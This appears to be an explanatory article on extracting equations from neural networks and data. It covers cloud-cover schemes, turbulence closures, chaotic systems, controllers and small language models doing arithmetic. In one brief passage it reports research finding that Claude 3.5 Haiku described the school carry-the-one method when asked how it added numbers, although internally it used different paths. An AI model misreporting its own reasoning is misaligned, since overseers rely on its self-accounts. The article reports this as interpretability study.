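Here h is the relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, t is the temperature minus its average of 257 K (−16 °C), and g is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height. The amounts of cloud water, w, and cloud ice, i, are in milligrams per kilogram of air. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

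The first five terms describe humidity and temperature. Near the average, a rise of ten percentage points in humidity adds about 14 points of cloud cover, and one degree of warming removes about 1.5 points. The h² term makes cloud cover rise faster in humid air, but it also creates a turning point below which the formula would give more cloud as humidity fell. At average temperature, this turning point is at 32% humidity. Grundner and colleagues prevent the error by not letting the humidity in the formula go below the turning point, which affects about 1% of cases.

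The term 0.2g²(g + 3) helps with marine stratocumulus, the thin, low sheets of cloud off coasts such as California's. Above these clouds, the air abruptly becomes warmer and drier. A climate model's layers are about 300 m thick at that height, so a layer's average humidity can be too low to reveal the cloud, but the sharp drop in humidity above it is still visible. The term has a peak at g = −2, where it adds 80 points. For a layer at 285 K with 60% humidity and 20 mg/kg of cloud water, the formula gives no cloud if g is 0 but 78% cloud cover if g is −2.

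The same term also adds 80 points at g = 1, where humidity increases with height. Grundner and colleagues note that such gradients are common over the sea, which has 5 to 15% more cloud than land. This supports the sign of the effect but gives little evidence for its size. Below g = −3, the term turns negative, which they think is unlikely to have a physical cause.

The last term reduces cloud cover when there is little condensate. Ice affects this term about 3.8 times as much as liquid water does. At average humidity and temperature, with no gradient, 1 mg/kg of ice gives 21% cover, while the same amount of liquid gives none.

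The difference is surprising because the 2.5 km rule treats ice and liquid identically. But ice tends to be spread more thinly, so the same amount covers more small cells. Suppose a large cell contains 1,000 small ones and averages 2 mg/kg of condensate. If the condensate is spread over 200 small cells at 10 mg/kg each, the cover is 20%, but if it is concentrated in 50 cells at 40 mg/kg, the cover is 5%. Grundner and colleagues confirmed that large amounts of ice are rarer than large amounts of liquid in the fine simulation. This explains why ice has more influence, but it doesn't independently predict the factor of 3.8.

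### What each part contributes

To measure how much each part of the equation matters, Grundner and colleagues removed that part and refitted the remaining constants. They used both the simulation and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. The table shows the increase in mean squared error, which is 104 for the full equation on the simulation.

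| Part removed | Increase, simulation | Increase, ERA5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All humidity and temperature terms | 1,300 | 763 |
| The condensate term | 119 | 123 |
| Only cloud ice | 96 | 102 |
| Only cloud water | 88 | 63 |
| The humidity-gradient term | 18 | 0 |

How much accuracy a term adds depends on which other terms are present. Removing ice raises the error by 96 and removing liquid raises it by 88, but removing both raises it by 119, much less than the sum.

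The gradient term contributes little on average because it matters mainly for one type of cloud.

### A description of the simulation, not of a network

Beucler and colleagues call the search symbolic distillation, but PySR fitted the equation to cloud cover from the simulation rather than to a network's predictions. The networks were used to select the inputs and as a benchmark for accuracy. The equation therefore summarizes the simulated clouds, and nobody has measured how closely it matches any of the networks. Given the errors in the table, its predictions must typically differ from those of the five-input network by at least 2.1 points.

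In climate modelling, fitting an equation directly to the data avoids copying a network's mistakes. When the other inputs are held at their averages, the 24-input network predicts less cloud as humidity rises above 95%. An equation meant to explain the network would have to reproduce this mistake, which should be left out of a climate model.

### How to read the curve of error against complexity

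A sharp bend in the Pareto front, where a few terms remove most of the error and further terms barely help, suggests a compact pattern. The particle experiment had such a bend. Its error halved just before the inverse-square law was complete, then almost stopped falling. If the error instead falls slowly, with every term helping a little, there is no natural place to stop adding terms, and each formula is one of many possible summaries.

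The squared error in predicted cloud cover falls steeply up to about ten parameters, then much more slowly. It drops from as much as 625 for the Sundqvist scheme to 107 for the simpler PySR equation. One more parameter reduces it to 104, and a PySR equation with 19 parameters does no better. A neural network with the same inputs reduced the error to about 66, but it needed roughly a thousand parameters.

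But more than one formula can fit a bend. Grundner and colleagues list five PySR equations that have squared errors between 104 and 107 but treat the humidity gradient differently. The simpler equation on the front replaces 0.2g²(g + 3) with 0.36g², which has no peak at −2. At that gradient it adds 144 points instead of 80, and at −3 it adds 324 points instead of none. Gradients this steep are too rare for the overall error to be useful in choosing between the two equations. Average cloud cover in the simulation also peaks near −2, which gives the peak some independent support.

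The greater influence of ice is more consistent across equations. In all five, ice counts 3.3 to 3.8 times as much as liquid, and two of the GP-GOMEA equations have a similar term with ratios of 5.3 and 5.9. A feature that appears in different equations, even those found by different search programs, is more likely to reflect the data than one that appears only in the winning equation.

The curve also depends on how one measures complexity. Grundner and colleagues counted parameters, so their measure treats sin(exp(ax)) and ax, which each have one parameter, as equally simple. They could apply this measure to both equations and networks, but some of the networks had more parameters than they needed.

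It also includes only the models that someone tried. None of the listed equations has more than 19 parameters, and one with 50 might be more accurate than these but less accurate than the networks. The researchers did fit separate equations for four types of cloud, with 33 parameters in total, but the squared error rose to about 113. If the search had found the best equations, using four would have been at least as accurate as using one for every cloud type. The higher error therefore reflects the search and how the researchers chose among its results, and doesn't show that extra parameters are useless.

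### Errors that no formula in the same inputs can remove

The chosen equation leaves 6.0% of the variation in cloud cover unexplained, compared with 3.8% for the five-input network and 1.8% for the 24-input network. About half the gap between the equation and the 24-input network therefore comes from the shape of the formula, and a better formula with the same five inputs could close that half. The rest comes from missing inputs.

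This division is approximate because a network's error is only an estimate of the lowest error possible with its inputs. Better training might reduce the network's error, and a different set of five inputs might work better.

The whole-column network receives the conditions at every height but does slightly worse than the 24-input network, which receives only one level's values and vertical derivatives plus a few surface properties. This shows that the missing information isn't mainly about distant layers of air. Grundner and colleagues attribute the difference to the 24-input network's wind speed data and to its training set, which contained fewer clear cells. Ten local inputs are enough for a typical error of 5.9 points. PySR used only five or six inputs however many were available, so the search limits how much of this information an equation can include.

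Missing inputs matter much more for tropical rainfall. Beucler and colleagues predicted rainfall over cells about 140 km wide and got an R² of about 0.5 from the cells' averages. Adding the fine pattern of moisture within each cell raised it to about 0.9. Climate models don't have that pattern. Without it, adding the averages from the previous two 15-minute steps raised R² from about 0.5 to about 0.7, because the recent past gives some information about how the moisture is arranged.

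In *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*, Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues (2026) turned such a memory into equations. They trained a network to compress past conditions into a few variables, then looked for equations describing how those variables change. Unlike the cloud equation, these were fitted to quantities inside a network.

Before searching for an equation, the researchers trained another flexible network on the inputs that the search would use. If it predicted the changes badly, they adjusted the original network instead of starting a search that would probably fail. This test is much faster than symbolic regression, but it doesn't prove that no formula exists, because bad training can also cause a bad prediction. Simple linear equations eventually recovered most of the benefit of the network's memory, both in a toy model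 of the atmosphere and in predictions of rainfall from stored simulation data.

### Retuning the equation for other data

No cloud model worked well on ERA5 without retuning, and every R² was below 0.15. Grundner and colleagues then adjusted each model's parameters using the 27 layers of a single column of air at one moment. The equation's typical error on the whole dataset fell to 12.1 points, compared with 14.1 for the five-input network. With a year of data from one column, the network was more accurate than the equation. With 100 columns and all the available times, the error was about 7.8 points for the equation and 5.4 for the network.

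The equation's advantage is therefore that it needs very little new data, but retuning changed its constants considerably. The constant that controls the gradient term halved, and because the formula cubes it, the term shrank to an eighth of its size. The two condensate constants became about six times larger. A physical constant such as the strength of gravity would not change between datasets, so the equation is closer to a traditional cloud scheme, with a reusable form and settings that depend on the data.

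### Inside a climate model

A formula that fits stored data can still fail once its outputs feed back into a simulation. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (2025), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues tested this by putting the equation into ICON's atmospheric model. When the equation kept its original constants, the simulated energy flows at the top of the atmosphere were far from the observed ones.

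Grundner and colleagues therefore used an optimisation program to adjust 24 parameters, ten of them in the equation, to match global observations. They started with two-day simulations and moved on to year-long ones. They report in the preprint that the equation's offset fell from 0.44 to 0.12 and its sensitivity to temperature nearly doubled, while the gradient term barely changed.

In a 20-year simulation, the retuned model's error in average cloud cover was 15% lower than that of ICON with its old scheme and similar tuning. The error fell by 75% over the Southern Ocean and by 44% in the main stratocumulus regions. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2026) presented the same regional results, under the same title, at a geosciences conference in May.

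To separate the equation's contribution from the tuning's, the researchers swapped the two cloud schemes and retuned only the one they had inserted. The table shows the error with the old scheme, then with the equation.

| Quantity | Rest of model tuned for old scheme | Rest of model tuned for equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud cover (percentage points) | 11.66 → 9.71 | 11.59 → 9.87 |
| Outgoing heat radiation (W/m²) | 8.62 → 8.03 | 8.16 → 8.34 |
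| Reflected sunlight (W/m²) | 11.41 → 12.22 | 14.64 → 11.30 |

Of the three quantities, only cloud cover improves in both columns. Each radiation error rises in one of them, so the benefit for radiation depends on how the rest of the model is tuned. The 2025 paper concludes that the equation robustly improves all three quantities, but it bases this on the average of the two columns. Large errors in cloud cover remain near the poles.

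The researchers also ran the model with the sea surface 4 °C warmer. It produced higher cloud tops and less low cloud outside the polar regions, as many climate models do. No observations exist for such a climate, so the agreement makes the equation's response plausible but doesn't confirm its size. The equation's form is a reason for caution, because with the original constants, air at 90% humidity gets cloudier with further warming once it is above about 21 °C. This breaks one of the researchers' own physical rules, although about a fifth of the simulation data they checked breaks it too.

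## Turbulence, chaos and controllers: equations that fit but fail when run forward

Grundner and colleagues had to retune their cloud equation before it worked inside a climate model. In a test on stored data, a formula always gets correct inputs, but in a simulation each step starts from the results of earlier steps, including their errors.

Suppose a ripple in a fluid shrinks by 1% per time step, but an extracted formula makes it grow by 1%. Over a single step, the formula looks excellent. Its predictions are only 2% too high, and they correlate perfectly with the true values because both are fixed multiples of the same starting height. The table shows what happens to a ripple that starts at height 1 when the formula runs on its own output.

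| Steps | True height | Formula's height |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.70 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 145 |

The formula gets a tiny effect the wrong way round, and over a long run that tiny effect decides everything.

A run can also drift into states missing from the data, where nothing constrained the formula. In a chaotic system, even a nearly perfect formula eventually diverges from the true path because the system amplifies small differences.

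### The same closure every time

Turbulent air and water contain eddies of many sizes, usually too many for a computer to follow. A large-eddy simulation computes the large ones on a coarse grid and uses a formula, called a closure, for the effect of the rest. The closure is needed because the equations of motion contain products of velocities, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. If half the air in a grid cell moves at 1 m/s and the other half at 3 m/s, the average speed is 2 and its square is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. The coarse simulation computes only the average speed, so the closure has to supply the missing 1, which is called the subgrid stress.

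Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, simulated two-dimensional turbulence and convection (a fluid heated from below) in full detail. They averaged the results onto grids 4 to 64 times coarser and calculated the subgrid stresses and heat fluxes. They fitted equations directly to these values rather than to a neural network, but the same kind of search and the same measures of fit apply to extracting equations from a network.

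Their method resembles SINDy, but it removes terms whose coefficients are too uncertain instead of too small. The library for the stress had 546 terms built from velocity derivatives. A looser threshold keeps more terms, and the researchers set the threshold at the elbow, or sharp bend, in the curve of fit.

In every two-dimensional flow they tried, and with three of their four ways of averaging, they got the same closure. One component of it is

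τₓₓ = (Δ²/12) × [(∂u/∂x)² + (∂u/∂y)²]

where u is the averaged velocity in the x direction and Δ is the width over which the researchers averaged. The 12 applies to the two simplest kinds of averaging, for which the fitted values were between about 10.9 and 11.8. A single snapshot of the flow gave practically the same result as 100.

The closure the regression found has been known since the 1970s as the nonlinear gradient model. To derive it, suppose the velocity changes linearly across a cell, with slope s. At a distance r from the centre, it differs from its average by s × r. The average of the squared velocity therefore exceeds the square of the average velocity by s² times the average of r², which is Δ²/12 for a cell of width Δ. This is the first term of a Taylor series that continues with the curvature of the velocity. The derivation applies to averages of any smooth function, whether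 or not it describes turbulence or even a fluid, which explains why the coefficients didn't change from one flow to another.

In two-dimensional turbulence, the predicted stresses had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true ones. In convection, the correlations for the heat flux ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. But every simulation that used these closures failed, at every resolution. Fine ripples appeared and grew until the simulation broke down.

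### A stress that transfers no energy

In a real flow, small eddies take energy from the large ones in some places and return it in others (backscatter). The rate of transfer depends on the stress and on how the large-scale flow stretches the fluid. In two dimensions, the gradient model makes this rate exactly zero.

To see why, let a = ∂u/∂x, b = ∂u/∂y and c = ∂v/∂x, where v is the velocity in the y direction. The fluid can't be compressed, so ∂v/∂y = −a. Leaving out the factor Δ²/12, the model's stresses are τₓₓ = a² + b², τᵧᵧ = a² + c² and τₓᵧ = a(c − b). The rate at which the large eddies lose energy is

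−[aτₓₓ − aτᵧᵧ + (b + c)τₓᵧ] = −a[(b² − c²) + (c² − b²)] = 0

The terms cancel at every point in any flow, so the model misses both the drain and the backscatter of energy, even though it gets the pattern of the stress almost right. Jakhar and colleagues think this is the likely cause of the instability in two dimensions.

Other checks would not have revealed the problem. The model reproduced the transfer of enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid spins, with a correlation above 0.95. In convection, where the researchers averaged only horizontally, the terms don't cancel and the model also reproduced the transfer of kinetic energy mostly well, but the simulations still broke down. The only weakness the researchers found there was in the backscatter of potential energy, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76, so the failure may have a different cause in each flow.

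An older type of closure treats the small eddies as extra viscosity. Its correlation with the true stress is below 0.5, but it always drains energy and gives stable simulations. Ranking closures by correlation therefore puts an unusable closure above this one, which engineers have relied on for decades.

The measure of fit alone doesn't explain the failure. Jakhar and colleagues point to an earlier neural network that Guan and colleagues had trained with essentially the same squared error. Its correlation was also above 0.95, but its simulations were stable and accurate. The network learned its own building blocks instead of choosing a few terms from a library. Jakhar and colleagues didn't try fitting a short formula to that network's outputs, but the result would probably be the gradient model again, because the same term dominates the stress that the network reproduces. If so, the formula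 would agree closely with the network at single points but fail in simulations where the network works.

### The true stress depends on the filter

The stresses used as the truth were also not unique, because the researchers calculated them by filtering the detailed simulation and could reasonably have used any of several filters. A box filter takes a plain average over a square, and a Gaussian filter gives nearby points more weight. With matching widths, these two give similar stresses. Applying one after the other doubles the average of r², so the coefficient rises from 1/12 to 1/6 and the stresses roughly double.

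A sharp filter, which removes every wave shorter than a cutoff and leaves the rest unchanged, gives much weaker stresses with much finer patterns. The average of r² is undefined for this filter, so the derivation above doesn't apply. The search found no consistent equation for these stresses, and its correlations stayed below 0.4. Guan and colleagues couldn't train neural networks on them successfully either.

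All these stresses came from the same simulated flows, and their values depend partly on the researchers' choice of filter. A correlation of 0.99 measures agreement with those values. This problem affects networks and equations equally, and it is one reason to judge a closure by the simulation it produces.

### Selecting for energy as well as fit

The repair in two dimensions turned out to be one more term. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, kept the regression method and enlarged the library to 930 terms. They changed the rule for choosing among the results, so that an equation also had to reproduce the drain and backscatter of energy. The elbow of the curve then moved to a longer equation, which adds this to τₓₓ:

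(Δ⁴/288) × [(∂²u/∂x²)² + 2(∂²u/∂x∂y)² + (∂²u/∂y²)²]

This is the next term of the same Taylor series. The old rule had stopped before it because the fit to the stress was already so good that adding another term could hardly improve it.

The longer equation transfers about 62% as much energy between scales as the true stress does, while the gradient model transfers none. Simulations with the longer equation were stable as long as the coarse grid captured more than 80% of the enstrophy. They also reproduced the frequency of extremely strong vortices, which the viscosity closures did not. This is good evidence that the missing energy transfer caused the original failure, although the new term also changes other properties of the stress. A third term raised the transfer to 78% but did not improve the simulations. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could have derived the longer equation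 decades ago, but researchers had mostly given up on gradient models because it was unclear why they failed.

Three-dimensional flows have needed other remedies. In *Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training*, Friess, Prakash and Evans (2026) added a penalty to the regression for equations that drain the wrong amount of energy from the flow. In many of their tests, the resulting polynomials were about as accurate as a neural network with the same built-in symmetries and took much less computation to run.

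A closure can also be trained on the flow it produces. *Training of particle-turbulence sub-grid-scale closures with just particle data* (2026) reports that regression on the closure itself gave a seemingly reasonable fit but not a viable model, whereas training only on data about particles carried by the flow worked. In *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD* (2026), Liu, Fan and colleagues had language models propose closures, then trained the constants inside the running simulation. This is difficult because turbulence is chaotic, so the effect of a small change in a constant can grow exponentially during a run and make the calculated gradient useless for training. Liu, Fan and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient over only the last part of each run, which makes it somewhat biased but usable.

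### An equation that outperformed its network

The Lorenz system is a much smaller example of chaos, with only three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − 2.7z

Its path circles endlessly around two lobes without repeating itself. The distance between two paths that start close together multiplies by roughly 2.5 per unit of time, so a difference of one part in a million grows to the size of the lobes within about 15 units.

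Tan and colleagues simulated a single path of 160,000 steps, each 0.01 time units long, and trained their model on the first half. They mixed the three variables into ten to hide them, as if ten instruments were recording the system. The model compresses the ten numbers back to three with a linear layer, uses a small network to predict how fast the three numbers change, and converts the result back to ten. They then ran PySR on the small network's inputs and outputs, allowing only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

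The extracted equations differ from the Lorenz equations. Some difference is unavoidable, because the linear layer can learn any mixture of x, y and z. But the Lorenz equations contain no terms above quadratic, and a linear change of variables can't introduce any. Two of the three extracted equations contain cubic terms, such as 0.01x₁x₂², which must come from errors in the network or in the search. When Tan and colleagues ran the equations forward and converted the result back to the original variables, it still traced out the two lobes.

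On the second half of the original path, the mean squared error in the rates of change was 8.2 for the network and 15.7 for the equations. Retraining the linear layer around the fixed equations reduced the latter to 12.7. All three errors are tiny compared with the total variance of 8,631. Tan and colleagues then tried 200 new paths with random starting points, and both versions with equations predicted these much better than the network did. The network's error was so large that the researchers plotted the other two again without it.

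Between these tests, the starting points changed and the errors gained time to build up, so the results don't separate the two effects. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned piecemeal rules that suited its one training path. The network's form may also have contributed. It was made of linear pieces, so its output continues in straight lines far from the training data, while the products in the Lorenz equations keep curving. A polynomial with roughly the right products would extrapolate better.

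The equations predict the Lorenz system better than the network does because the extraction removed the faults that made the network fail. That also makes them worse as an explanation of the network, since an engineer who used them to find out how the network behaves from a new starting point would get the wrong answer.

### Controllers with bad orbits

An extracted formula can also perform worse than its network, even when their average scores are similar. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) studies controllers for two standard problems. In the simpler one, a motor must swing a pendulum up and balance it. The controller receives the pendulum's angle θ from the upright position (as a sine and cosine) and its speed ω, and outputs a torque. Each time step subtracts a penalty from the score, mainly the square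 of the angle, so the best possible score is zero.

The researchers trained a deep network and used PySR to fit formulas to its outputs. The fitted formula on its own was a bad controller, with an average score of −1,061 compared with −149 for the network. One plausible reason is that the regression counts errors in all the sampled states, while balancing depends on small corrections near the top. Cyranka and colleagues then tuned the formula's constants to improve the score. One result was

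torque = [1.2 sin θ − (42.47 sin θ + 10.59ω) cos θ] / 5.06

with an average score of −165. The tuning rewarded good control and not agreement with the network, so this formula is better understood as a new controller than as a description of the old one.

They then tested the controllers in slightly different simulators. The training simulator had used time steps of 0.05 seconds and updated the speed first, then used the new speed to update the angle. The explicit Euler method updates the angle with the old speed instead, which tends to add a little energy to a swinging pendulum. The table shows average scores over 100 runs, including those for a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published earlier.

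| Controller | Training simulator | Half the time step | Explicit Euler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep network | −149 | −298 | −138 |
| Network with ten neurons | −157 | −311 | −304 |
| Earlier published formula | −150 | −318 | −703 |
| Extracted formula, tuned by evolution | −165 | −331 | −659 |
| Extracted formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −431 | −604 |

Halving the time step doubles the number of steps that count towards the score, so a score twice as negative means no real change in performance. Allowing for this, the smaller step did almost no harm on average. Changing the update method made every controller except the deep network perform worse.

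The average also hides rare failures. Cyranka and colleagues searched for the starting points with the worst scores and found motions that repeat forever and never settle at the top. They proved that these orbits exist using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value, so rounding errors can't create a false orbit. For the earlier published formula, they proved such orbits exist under both update methods at time steps down to 0.001 seconds, so the orbits are not a side effect of coarse steps. The coarse training simulator may even have concealed them, since the proof for its update method covers only the smaller steps.

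The published formula divides by cos θ, which is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, and the researchers suspected that this division caused its bad orbits. But their own formulas, which don't divide by cos θ, also produced bad orbits, in one case even in the training simulator.

The worst score found for an extracted formula was −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which is 1,000 times −π², the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving. Both extracted formulas in the table give no torque in that position, because every term contains either sin θ or ω, and both are zero. Under the explicit Euler method, the worst score for the published formula was −5,391, compared with −401 for the deep network. The search found no stable repeating orbits for the deep network on this task.

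In the harder problem, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The deep network again had better average scores than the formula, and its averages hardly changed with the update method. But its worst runs sometimes scored very badly. On a measure that also penalises speed, at half the usual time step, the deep network's worst run scored about −396,000, compared with about −11,000 for the formula's. Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers become more robust as they gain parameters. Their averages support this, but these worst cases do not, and two small problems are little evidence for a general rule.

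An engineer who checks a network by analysing a formula extracted from it could be misled. The analysis would have pointed to failures that the network apparently doesn't have on the pendulum, and could have missed real ones on the cart.

### Small errors at single points, large errors along a path

A short trial run can help choose between the formulas on a Pareto front. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) does this for a magnet that levitates above a coil. A neural controller adjusts the current to keep the magnet at a requested height. The researchers wanted to find sequences of requested heights that make the system break its safety requirements, using as few experiments as possible.

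The researchers first trained a neural ODE, a network that outputs rates of change. Adding up these rates over time gives a predicted path, which is compared with recorded paths during training. The researchers then used symbolic regression to fit formulas of complexity up to 30 to the network's rates. The formula of complexity 30 fitted these rates best, but when they ran every candidate forward, a formula of complexity 23 matched the recorded data better.

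The two measures can disagree because errors at single points can add up or cancel over time, depending on their signs. A formula whose rate is always 0.01 too high drifts by 0.1 in ten seconds. If the rate alternates between 0.03 too high and 0.03 too low, switching every tenth of a second, the position is never wrong by more than 0.003, although the squared error in the rate is nine times as large. The measures may also disagree because the sampled points give little weight to the states where the system spends most of its time.

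Kötz and colleagues therefore used the rates of change to generate candidate formulas and the paths to choose among them. This is practical because running a few dozen finished formulas forward takes far less computing than running every formula the search considers. They also discarded formulas that were unstable or did not depend on the requested height. They then used the chosen formula to design a sequence of requests likely to cause a failure, and tried that sequence on the original system. If nothing failed, they added the new recording to the data and repeated the process. For two of the three requirements, they found a real failure within four rounds every time.

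They still favoured accuracy over fidelity when choosing a formula, because they compared the paths with recordings of the magnet and not with the neural ODE's predictions. Explaining the neural ODE would require comparing the paths with those predictions, which needs no further experiments because the network can generate as many paths as necessary.

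## Language models: formulas for arithmetic and for whole layers

Nobody expects a short formula for the next word of a text, but language models also do arithmetic, where the correct answer has one. A network can still compute that answer using a different method. In the best-understood case, a very small transformer adds whole numbers using cosines.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. By examining the weights and activations, they found that the network places each number on a circle, at an angle of wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the angles using a standard identity:

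cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets a score, a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few values of k. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1. If the network used only k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number up would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores −1.97.

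This sum accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers found it by inspection, not symbolic regression. A search on the network's inputs and final answers could at best have returned "the remainder of a + b", which is correct but does not reveal the cosines.

It was less clear how the network's middle layer helps to combine the angles, since each of its neurons only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for closely related one-layer networks. Leaving out a factor that depends on a − b, a neuron's output is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), where the angle φ differs from neuron to neuron. The network multiplies this by roughly cos(2φ + wc) and adds up the results. With many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the sum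 approximates an integral that has a closed form:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(2φ + wc) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from 0 to 2π

Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve, as in numerical integration. With sixteen evenly spaced neurons, the error would be at most about 4% of the integral's maximum value. The integral describes all the neurons at once, whereas writing out the layer neuron by neuron gives a long sum with no obvious meaning.

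Yip and colleagues also proved limits on how far the layer can depart from this description. Calculating a limit takes time proportional to the number of weights, and the limit holds for every input. Nobody has proved comparable limits for the formulas extracted from larger language models.

### Formulas for a small language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues applied symbolic regression to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. They tested addition, multiplication, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit and counting the 1s in a binary string. For each task, a program inserted numbers into a written question. The model wrote up to 250 tokens in response, often with numbered steps, and the program extracted the answer. The regression used only the numbers in the question and the extracted answer, so any formula it returned describes the combined effect of many token predictions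 and the extraction program, not a single calculation inside the network.

SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations*, a notebook that accompanies the software, gives the chosen formulas with more digits than the paper does. For multiplying x₀ by x₁, the formula is

x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.656 − 31.26 sin x₀))

and for converting a temperature of x degrees Celsius, it is

x × (1.678 + 1/(x − 168.86) + 1/(x − 129.65) + 1/(x − 51.87)) + 32.11

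An early version of the paper runs together some terms in the temperature formula, and the formula as printed there converts 30 °C to about 32 °F.

Tan and colleagues report that the correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, although PySR gave a longer one a better score. They think this suggests that the model mostly gets the tasks right but makes some systematic errors. For temperature conversion, however, the formula had the correct linear form but the wrong constants. The linear formula on the Pareto front in the notebook is 2.08x + 19.1, which converts 30 °C to 82 °F instead of 86 °F.

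### A sine wave fitted to one wrong answer

If the sine in the multiplication formula reflected a real bias in the model, the model's errors would rise and fall as the first factor changed. The table shows the formula's predictions, calculated with the notebook's full constants.

| First factor | Number by which the formula multiplies the second factor |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 100.06 |
| 377 | 377.73 |
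| 223 | −115 |
| 933 | about 1 |

The formula is almost the same as ordinary multiplication at 100 and 377. For about 98% of whole numbers, the extra term is between −1 and 1. It becomes large only when 31.26 sin x₀ is very close to 1.656, because the formula then divides by almost zero. This happens at 223, where the formula gives about −11,500 for 223 × 100. A model is unlikely to give a negative answer to that question, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

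It also happens at 933, which seems to be why the sine is there. The search used only 50 random pairs of numbers, and several formulas on the front make a huge correction for a single pair, 933 × 982. One of them uses division by x₁ − 982.95 instead of a sine. The correct product is 916,206, but the chosen formula gives roughly 1,000.

The published errors support this explanation. Ordinary multiplication has a mean squared error of 16.76 billion on the 50 pairs. If the recorded answer for 933 × 982 was 916, the digits before the comma in 916,206, that one mistake accounts for all but 3.8 million of this error. The chosen formula's error is 3.9 million, so its sine term would correct that one answer and explain none of the other mistakes. The model may have written the wrong number, or the program may have misread its answer.

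A formula that divides by a number close to zero is also extremely sensitive to its constants. With the paper's rounded values of 1.66 and 31.3, this one gives about 1.67 million for 933 × 982 instead of roughly 1,000.

The addition results show the same problem. The SymTorch notebook contains two searches, apparently on the same 50 sums, since their simplest formulas have identical errors. The formula chosen in one search contains the sine of the first number, while the formula chosen in the other contains the sine of the second. Both also have a term that becomes very large when the first number is near 69 or 70, which again looks like a correction for one bad answer.

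PySR's default limit of 1.5 times the lowest error on the front makes such corrections hard to avoid. A single answer that is wrong by nearly a million puts the error of ordinary multiplication far above that limit, even if the formula fits every other answer well.

### Real mistakes that the formulas miss

The search would have missed a real repeating pattern because its settings allowed only the sine of a single symbol. Any sine wave in x₀ therefore had to repeat every 2π, or about 6.28, while mistakes in decimal arithmetic are more likely to repeat every 10 or 100. The same setting would also have made it hard to find the cosines in the small network, which need an adjustable frequency.

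In one of the notebook's examples, the model answers 972 + 373 with 1,445, which is 100 too high. Only the hundreds digit is wrong, possibly because the model carried incorrectly. A compact formula for this error needs an operation that picks out digits, such as rounding down or taking a remainder, and the search included neither.

The temperature formula may reflect another real mistake by the model. It spikes to 510 °F at 52 °C and about 1,544 °F at 169 °C. On these two questions, the model may have multiplied by 9 and added 32 without dividing by 5, which would give 500 and 1,553. At 30 °C, the formula gives 81 °F, although the notebook shows the model correctly answering 86 °F. The formula's typical error on the 50 sampled answers is 38 °F.

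The counting test in the notebook used 25 random strings of four binary digits, although the paper describes strings of six. The model's average answer was 2.92, whereas such strings contain two 1s on average. The chosen formula fits the model's answers almost perfectly, with 29 nodes and seven constants. But only 16 such strings exist, and a polynomial with 16 coefficients can match any set of answers to them. The formula is therefore closer to a compressed table of answers than to a method of counting.

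Tan and colleagues suggest that counting may be hard because of theoretical limits on transformers. Those limits concern handling arbitrarily long strings, so they can't explain failures on four digits, for which a network needs to memorise only 16 answers.

### Many rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of several larger language models doing arithmetic and found that most of the computation came from a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as the result lying in a certain range or one of the numbers leaving a certain remainder, and favours answers that fit it. For 47 + 38, a neuron that favours answers between 80 and 90 and another that favours answers ending in 5 would together favour 85.

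Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar split in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, its answer described the carry-the-one method taught in schools.

If all these rules work, the model's answers match x₀ + x₁ exactly, but the formula describes only the answers, not how the network produces them. If some rules fail, the error depends on which ones and can affect a single digit or a narrow range of numbers. A search for one smooth correction to x₀ + x₁ is badly suited to such errors.

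Extracting a formula for each neuron might work better, provided the building blocks include ranges and remainders. Each formula could be short, but the complete explanation would be a long list of them and an account of how the rules combine. No known single expression summarises these neurons, unlike those in the modular addition network, which all follow one integral.

### Replacing layers with equations

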